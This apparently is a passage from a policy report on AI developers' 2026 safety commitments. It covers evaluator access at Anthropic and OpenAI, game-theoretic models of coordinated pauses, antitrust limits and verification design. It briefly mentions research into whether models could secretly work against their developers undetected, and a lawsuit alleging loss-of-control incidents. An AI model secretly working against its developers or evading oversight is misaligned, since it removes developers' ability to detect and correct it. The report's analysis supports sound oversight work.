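Nadella attended the meeting without signing, as did Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. Both companies had signed at Seoul, and Nadella had supported embedded evaluators less than three weeks earlier. Microsoft and Amazon may have objected to something in the text, or the White House may not have asked them to sign. The Accord set no minimum level of participation, so it could take effect without their signatures.

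The Accord also left evaluators in a weak position. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that, without uniform rules, evaluators depend on the companies they assess. Their methods are also limited. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results are informative about other settings. Even a company that keeps its promise to admit an evaluator may learn less about its models than the public expects.

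### What Anthropic delivered

Anthropic began to carry out its promise on 15 October, 33 days after Amodei made it. The company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give employee-like access to a team from METR. The team has six members. They have company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

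METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how Anthropic builds its models. METR can then say publicly what kind of material it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which cites a TechCrunch article. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

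This is one of the few acts in the record in which a company kept a public promise and gave something up to do so. Anthropic gave up the right to suppress anything embarrassing that METR discovers. It can only partly reverse this, because it could presumably end the arrangement, but six people would still know what they had seen.

UA.News describes three levels of access for evaluators, with METR alone at the top. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, is at the lowest level. It carries out narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture and has begun discussions with Hugging Face.

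Most of what is known about METR's terms comes from Anthropic's own announcement. METR's reports will be a better test, particularly if they criticise a decision Anthropic has already made. So far, the company has kept its promise for one team of evaluators.

### What OpenAI delivered

OpenAI took about twice as long, announcing agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's promise. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four will see some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data and unreleased versions of models. How much each firm sees depends on its task.

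Those tasks are narrower than METR's at Anthropic. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether its models behave as intended. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some of what it learns.

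A team of six from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Under the terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

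If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must also involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to have permission to talk to employees at all. None of the four can read the internal messaging system.

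OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list. Both points are reasonable, and a first arrangement may well be more cautious than later ones. But Altman had promised employee-like access, and employees do not normally need the company's permission to talk to colleagues about work.

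Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomes the agreements but concludes that they do not meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented them as part of its commitments under the Accord and did not mention the earlier promise. This matters because the Accord's commitment is only to have an independent evaluator, which OpenAI now has. OpenAI has therefore probably met that part of the Accord but has so far only partly kept Altman's promise.

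The forum's conditions give a similar result. Apollo must get confirmation before it reports what employees say, which is hard to reconcile with full editorial control. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which is some evidence of its independence, but it is still awkward for an independent assessor to assess a possible buyer.

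OpenAI also had other reasons to act that week. ITPro reported that California sued the company, describing the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Legal and political pressure may therefore have contributed as much to the agreements as Anthropic's example did.

### The remaining signatories

No comparable programme at Google, Meta, xAI or Microsoft was publicly known by the end of November 2026. The companies may have made arrangements without announcing them, and eleven weeks is a short time to negotiate access to closely guarded systems. Of the five executives whose posts the forum cited in September, only Amodei and Altman are known to have followed up with a programme.

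Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia promised in the Accord to work with an external auditor or evaluator. Officials from the administration's AI task force have since met all six signatories and set a deadline for an external auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline makes this promise easier to check than it was in September. It has no legal force unless the government adopts new rules, but a company that misses it will have to explain itself to officials it wants to stay on good terms with.

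The government has few people of its own to do the checking. The division of the Commerce Department that tests advanced models has a budget of ten million dollars a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had no permanent leader in early November and had stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two former officials also said that the government had recently asked the division's staff to report informally to a White House office. The division would be an obvious body to settle a dispute among the six companies over whether one of them had kept its pledge, but at present it would struggle to do so in public.

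No developer is publicly known to have promised to pause if named rivals pause too. In his essay, Amodei hopes that leading companies will agree to limit the speed of development, but Anthropic's commitment covers only evaluators. Cadena 3's *Google DeepMind inaugura un instituto para ampliar el debate* reports that Hassabis has proposed an American-led standards body whose work could extend to a coordinated slowdown if the situation became serious enough. His proposal does not commit Google DeepMind or anyone else to slowing down.

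## Whether the threshold model fits AI developers, and what a workable pledge would need

AI developers have not paused together, and this could be a stall, in which enough companies would hold back if others did but none will start. Or each company may prefer to carry on whatever the others do, in which case reassurance will not help. People who want a slowdown describe the problem both ways. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), a meaningful pause needs several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, which sounds like a threshold. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a game in which everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but whoever slows alone risks defeat.

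### Three versions of the same choice

Suppose five equal developers each decide whether to hold back, say by postponing their next large training run. The figures here are invented, and each developer gets zero if nobody holds back. In the first version, if at least three hold back, the danger falls and all five gain 10 each. Each developer that holds back loses 4.

| Threshold public good | 0 others hold back | 1 other | 2 others | 3 others | 4 others |
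|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | −4 | −4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Carry on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A prisoner's dilemma has no threshold. Each developer that holds back makes all five a little safer, which is worth 2 to each, and still gives up 4 itself.

| Prisoner's dilemma | 0 others hold back | 1 other | 2 others | 3 others | 4 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
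| Carry on | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

In a race, a single developer that continues can cause the disaster, so there is a benefit of 10 only if all five hold back. The 4 that each developer loses by holding back is also split equally among those that continue, as customers move to them.

| Race | 0 others hold back | 1 other | 2 others | 3 others | 4 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | 6 |
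| Carry on | 0 | 1 | 2.7 | 6 | 16 |

In all three games, each developer gets 6 if everyone holds back, but the games differ in what a developer gains by carrying on. In the threshold game, once exactly three have joined, a member that resumed would drop from 6 to 0, so all three keep holding back without enforcement. The other two get 10 by staying out. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer gains 2 by carrying on, however many others hold back. In the race, three members holding back would each lose 4, and the gain from carrying on rises from 4 when no other developer holds back to 10 when all the others do.

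A conditional pledge is safe to sign in any of these games, as long as it is binding. But in the prisoner's dilemma and the race, someone must still enforce it after it takes effect.

A race becomes a threshold problem if the danger is great enough. If universal restraint were worth more than 20 to each developer, each would do better by joining the other four than by being the only one to carry on. The threshold would then be all five, and a developer that expected even one rival to carry on would carry on too.

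The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a two-player model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute with similar results. The outcome depends on the size of the winner's advantage, how bad losing control would be and two other factors. Both players may pause, or both may race. They may also both prefer to pause but fear doing so alone, in which case a pledge could stall. Or the leader may pause while the laggard races to catch up. According to the newspaper, this last situation ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips.

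Which game the developers are playing therefore depends on how dangerous their executives think AI is, and public statements are poor evidence of what they think. In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking developers to pause large training runs for six months. No developer paused, which is consistent with all three games.

### Where developers differ from the model's members

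Nobody has measured how often pauses among AI developers stall, so below we infer from the theory and experiments whether each difference makes a stall more or less likely than in Battaglini and Palfrey's model.

Few companies are close to the frontier, and their leaders talk to one another. This should make a stall less likely, because most failures in the three-member group came from members not knowing who was willing. But inequality among the companies reduces the chance of success. Suppose that two of the three members must join, as before, but one particular member must be among them. The share of groups that could succeed falls from 50 to 37.5 per cent, even if nobody delays. An indispensable developer cannot leave its part to others, which removes one cause of delay, but it can bargain, as Russia did over the Kyoto Protocol.

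The number of indispensable developers depends on how long the pause lasts. Suppose that four rivals trail the leader by 1, 4, 8 and 14 months. Only the nearest rival can overtake the leader during a three-month pause, so the leader needs one partner. A six-month pause needs two partners, and a year-long pause needs three, or more if the followers can speed up by copying the leader.

This helps explain a disagreement about whether American companies could slow down enough on their own. Amodei believes even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably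 necessary.

The cost of pausing also changes as others join. In the basic model, a member gains nothing from someone else's commitment until the group succeeds. But a developer that carries on while a rival pauses may win the rival's customers at once. When that happens, waiting is profitable, which makes a stall more likely. The first company to pause also bears the highest cost, because each later signatory leaves one fewer competitor to take customers from those that have paused. A joint pause should therefore be harder to start than to continue.

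A developer that waits for safety can lose a considerable part of its lead. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the personal blog Tech Trenches, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But if the danger grows with each month of inaction, developers that take it seriously have a stronger reason to act.

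A developer that pauses training can also restart when it likes, having lost only the time that has passed. This makes moving first safer and a stall at the start less likely, but an agreement that reaches its threshold can still collapse if developers withdraw. A rival also learns little from a pause that may end next week. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Anthropic took this step alone and will extend the delay if its security has not improved enough by January.

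A pledge is more likely to stall when compliance is partly hidden, because a commitment that rivals doubt does not reduce the number of commitments they think are still needed. The students in Choi and colleagues' experiment succeeded less often when they could not see each other's contributions. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The company had already told prospective investors in October of a delay of more than a month, which provides some outside check because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

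Nobody knows how many developers must slow down, or for how long, before safety research can catch up. As the example of the six contributors showed, uncertainty about the threshold can turn certain success into certain failure, so it also makes a stall more likely. A written pledge can specify how many developers must join, which restores each signatory's reason to join, but reaching that number might not make anyone safer.

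Rivals in other countries are another obstacle. *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 GovAI proposal by Alaga and Schuett, argued that the fear of Chinese companies catching up was overblown. They expected pauses to be short, export controls to limit China's access to chips, and Chinese companies to avoid frontier models for fear of their own government. The last reason is much less convincing now, since Axios reports that Chinese models are closing the gap.

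Neither the US nor the Chinese government has welcomed the idea of a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump responded to Amodei's September essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI. If a long pause needs both countries, these responses look more like vetoes than a stall, because neither government has offered to slow down if the other does.

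### Three proposals for a joint pause

The proposals from GovAI and Anthropic concern companies, while a third concerns individual researchers. Its author put it out for comment in May 2026 but did not plan to organise it.

| | Coordinated pausing (2023) | Anthropic's offer (June 2026) | Researchers' pledge (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model fails tests for dangerous abilities | Others verifiably slow or stop; no danger level specified | Enough researchers across all the leading developers have signed |
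| Who counts | The frontier developers taking part | Developers at or near the frontier, in several countries | Researchers at seven American and Chinese developers |
| What binds | Public pressure, a contract, an audit agreement or a law | Nothing: Anthropic only "expects" that it would act | A personal promise, which signatories could revoke |
| Who verifies | Whistleblowers, other developers, a shared auditor or a regulator | Systems that do not yet exist | A website would confirm employers; nobody would confirm that work had stopped |
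| What early signatories risk | Pausing while outsiders carry on | Very little | Exposure, then loss of job or visa if the pledge takes effect |

Coordinated pausing begins with tests for abilities such as discovering software vulnerabilities or helping to develop biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and withholds it and similar models from the public. The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models. They resume once somebody has analysed the problem and the safeguards reach an agreed standard. Alaga and Schuett do not specify how dangerous a model must be to trigger a pause or which other models count as similar.

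With a trigger, developers give up little by signing today, but the trigger does not by itself make them more willing to sign. If a pause has a one-in-five chance of ever happening, both the expected sacrifice and the expected benefit fall to a fifth. The trigger helps later, because a failed test gives every developer the same evidence of danger at the same time. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent agreed that developers should pause if they find sufficiently dangerous abilities. But it is easy to agree in advance, and several developers have since weakened such promises.

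Alaga and Schuett warn that a developer lagging behind may want to trigger a pause to catch up, while a leader may trigger one dishonestly to delay its competitors. They therefore see particular promise in a single auditor that tests everyone's models and tells all of them when to stop. In 2023, they thought that only ARC Evals, since renamed METR, could do this.

METR now has access to both Anthropic and OpenAI, so part of this arrangement exists. But as far as is publicly known, neither company has agreed to stop if METR finds a dangerous model at the other. Alaga and Schuett also suggest that developers might accept such an auditor only if their main competitors did too, yet their scheme has no minimum membership. A clause delaying the scheme's start until named competitors had signed would address that concern.

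Anthropic argued in June that one developer could pause immediately, but that this would accomplish much less than a coordinated pause because it would change who leads without creating a wider process of deliberation. That is right if developers are in a race. In a threshold game, a lone pause also reduces how many more developers are needed to reach the threshold, which could bring others in. Lifland comes close to this view. He wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the offer of an agreement is serious. If China were determined to race anyway, he would resume research only as fast as needed to avoid losing to it. Being able to resume limits what the first developer to pause can lose, but nobody knows whether a pause of a few months would persuade the Chinese government.

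Anthropic also said that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This conditional pledge doesn't specify how many developers must take part. Read literally, it requires all of them, so any one could prevent the pledge from taking effect. Tech Trenches called it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". A lower threshold would be easier to meet. If five rivals each had an independent 80 per cent chance of stopping, the chance that all five would stop is 33 per cent, but the chance that at least four would is 74 per cent.

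Dawn reported that OpenAI, xAI, Alphabet, Meta and Mistral did not immediately say whether they would accept the offer. The day before Anthropic's post, OpenAI had written that decisions about the pace of AI should not belong to any one company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

The offer may no longer stand. On 30 November, Amodei wrote that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, interprets this as an objection to pausing without China, and would like Amodei to say whether he would want a pause that included everyone. Until he does, a rival willing to join a pause cannot be sure that Anthropic would join too.

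Under the researchers' pledge, each signatory would stop working on AI capabilities for an agreed number of months once enough peers had signed. A website would show how many had signed at each developer, without naming the developers. The author lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek as candidates.

Because the pledge doesn't take effect until enough people sign, early signatories don't risk walking out alone, but their names could still leak. Once it took effect, signatories could lose their jobs, and foreign researchers on some American visas would then have 60 days to find another sponsor. Researchers in China might also face retaliation from their government.

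The public count could mislead in both directions. While the threshold is far away, people can sign without expecting to act. As the count approaches it, signers who never meant to stop working have a reason to revoke their pledges, so the count could stall just below the target. A walkout would also matter less as AI systems do more of the research, and Anthropic believes the human role is already narrowing at every step.

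### What competition law allows

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against their harms, but they condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements to limit output. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that a court could condemn a joint pause outright because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

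Good intentions may not protect a pledge from antitrust law. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's defence that competitive bidding would endanger public safety. Felstead accepts that courts might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to people outside the industry. But a company could still face years of litigation, triple damages and separate cases from state attorneys general.

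The features that make a pause credible, which Felstead lists as commitment, notification, verification and consequences for cheating, also help to prove an illegal agreement. A company that pauses on its own faces little legal risk because there is no agreement, but other developers may not follow. The law discourages the conditional agreements that would protect the first mover, which makes a stall more likely.

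Felstead thinks separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another's products. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, says a court would view an agreement to slow development together very differently from one to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable. Only the first kind of agreement would slow development, and it is the legally riskier of the two.

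American officials doubt that developers need an antitrust exemption. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies seeking both new regulations and an exemption. OpenAI's chief lobbyist also saw no need for a waiver merely to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, promised a meeting to any developer with a concern. He alluded to a 2014 policy statement on sharing cyber threat information, but it concerns technical data and does not settle whether competitors may agree on a pace of development.

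The agencies also lack up-to-date general guidance on collaboration between competitors. They withdrew their guidelines in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. In May, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies to explicitly protect joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity.

The officials' suspicion is reasonable. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing would burden new companies and protect established ones. A pause that froze every company's position would appeal to the leading companies even if it did nothing for safety, so a leading company's support for a pause is weak evidence that the company fears the technology.

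Felstead considers legislation the least likely solution in the near term but the cleanest, because obeying a legal duty to stop is not a conspiracy. Amodei now says that only a law can ensure widespread compliance. Tech Trenches reports that he wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. A legal requirement would also remove the need for anyone to commit first.

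### How quickly someone must notice cheating

Anthropic notes that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer that secretly continued while others paused could take the lead. The New Indian Express compares this with the nuclear test ban of 1963. That treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but not underground tests, which they couldn't. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks the same as one answering users' questions.

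Amodei argues that evaluators embedded in a company could check whether it follows the practices it claims to. But thezvi doubts that either Anthropic or OpenAI has given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly because both have intellectual property to protect. A model can also change after inspectors have tested it, as GPT-4 did before its release. Alaga and Schuett suggest that the companies supplying the computing power compare digital fingerprints of the tested and released versions.

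The race example gives a rough idea of how long inspectors have to catch a cheat. Assume its figures are monthly payoffs and a pause has a one-in-twelve chance of ending after each month, so that it lasts a year on average. If all five developers keep their word, each expects 6 × 12, or 72. A developer that secretly carries on gets 16 a month until the others find out and resume, after which everybody gets zero. It expects about 68 in total if detection takes five months, and about 78 if it takes six. Inspectors therefore have about five months. If the pause lasts only three months on average, they have one month.

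They have even less time if the cheating developer keeps its lead after the others resume. A fixed end date makes matters worse, because a developer that starts cheating shortly before that date will escape punishment. The last of Schelling's hundred payments had the same problem.

### The case against slowing down

This report has so far counted slowing development as success, but many people think a slowdown would do harm. Amodei (2026) calls for one in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, yet he believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If Amodei is right, every month of delay means deaths that a faster pace would have prevented. A slowdown could also hurt people who have nothing to do with AI, because about 40 per cent of the stock market depends on expectations about AI, according to an Axios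 estimate.

Slowing down could increase the danger too. Suppose that the careful developers now in the lead run a 10 per cent risk of disaster, and that a pause would reduce this to 9 per cent if they kept the lead but raise it to 15 per cent if a less careful developer overtook them. The pause would do more harm than good if the chance of being overtaken were above one in six. People who agree about how dangerous AI is can still disagree about that chance. Alaga and Schuett add that developers might keep improving their methods during a pause and make a sudden leap when it ends.

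The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google signed *Pacing the Frontier* although he thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good. He prefers planning ahead to panicking in a crisis.

For someone who expects a pause to do net harm, the benefit *v* is negative, so no guarantee about what others will do would persuade her to join. If a pledge falls short because too many developers hold this view, it has not stalled in the sense used here, since too few of them would gain from its success. Those developers would consider its failure a good result, and if they are right about the risks, everyone else should too.

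### What a workable pledge would need

A pledge for developers that do want to slow down should cover something inspectors can observe. A promise not to start pretraining runs above a stated size is easier to check than a limit on how fast AI systems improve themselves. The size limit would have to cover runs split across several sites, or a developer could evade it.

The pledge should name the companies that could overtake the others during the pause, and take effect only once all of them have signed. It should require only a minimum number of signatures from the remaining developers, so that no minor developer has a veto. All signatories should pause on the same day, after the last required signature, so that whoever signs first doesn't have to pause before the others.

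A sensible first term would be three months, renewable. A small group of leaders could risk a pledge of that length if inspectors can detect cheating within weeks. A much shorter term would reveal little about which developers are serious. For example, Anthropic has promised not to use a new frontier model for capabilities research during the first 14 days after training it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, likens this to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour near a cliff in thick fog. The developers should renew the term only if agreed safety work remains unfinished, and should decide well before each term ends, so that nobody can count on a last month in which cheating goes unpunished.

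The same evaluator should work inside every signatory and have the right to tell the others promptly if one has resumed the paused work. It should report only whether each company is complying, because sharing technical or commercial plans would add to the legal risk. If one company cheats, the others should be free to resume at once. This threat deters only companies that prefer the joint pause to an open race.

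The companies should obtain legal clearance before they sign. The Justice Department reviews proposed collaborations on request, but its opinion would not bind private plaintiffs or the states, so a narrow law would be safer.

With that clearance, a developer would give up little by signing unless the others signed too. Refusing would therefore be informative, unlike today's silence. A company that refused a short, verified pause that all its closest rivals had accepted could no longer say it was only waiting for them.
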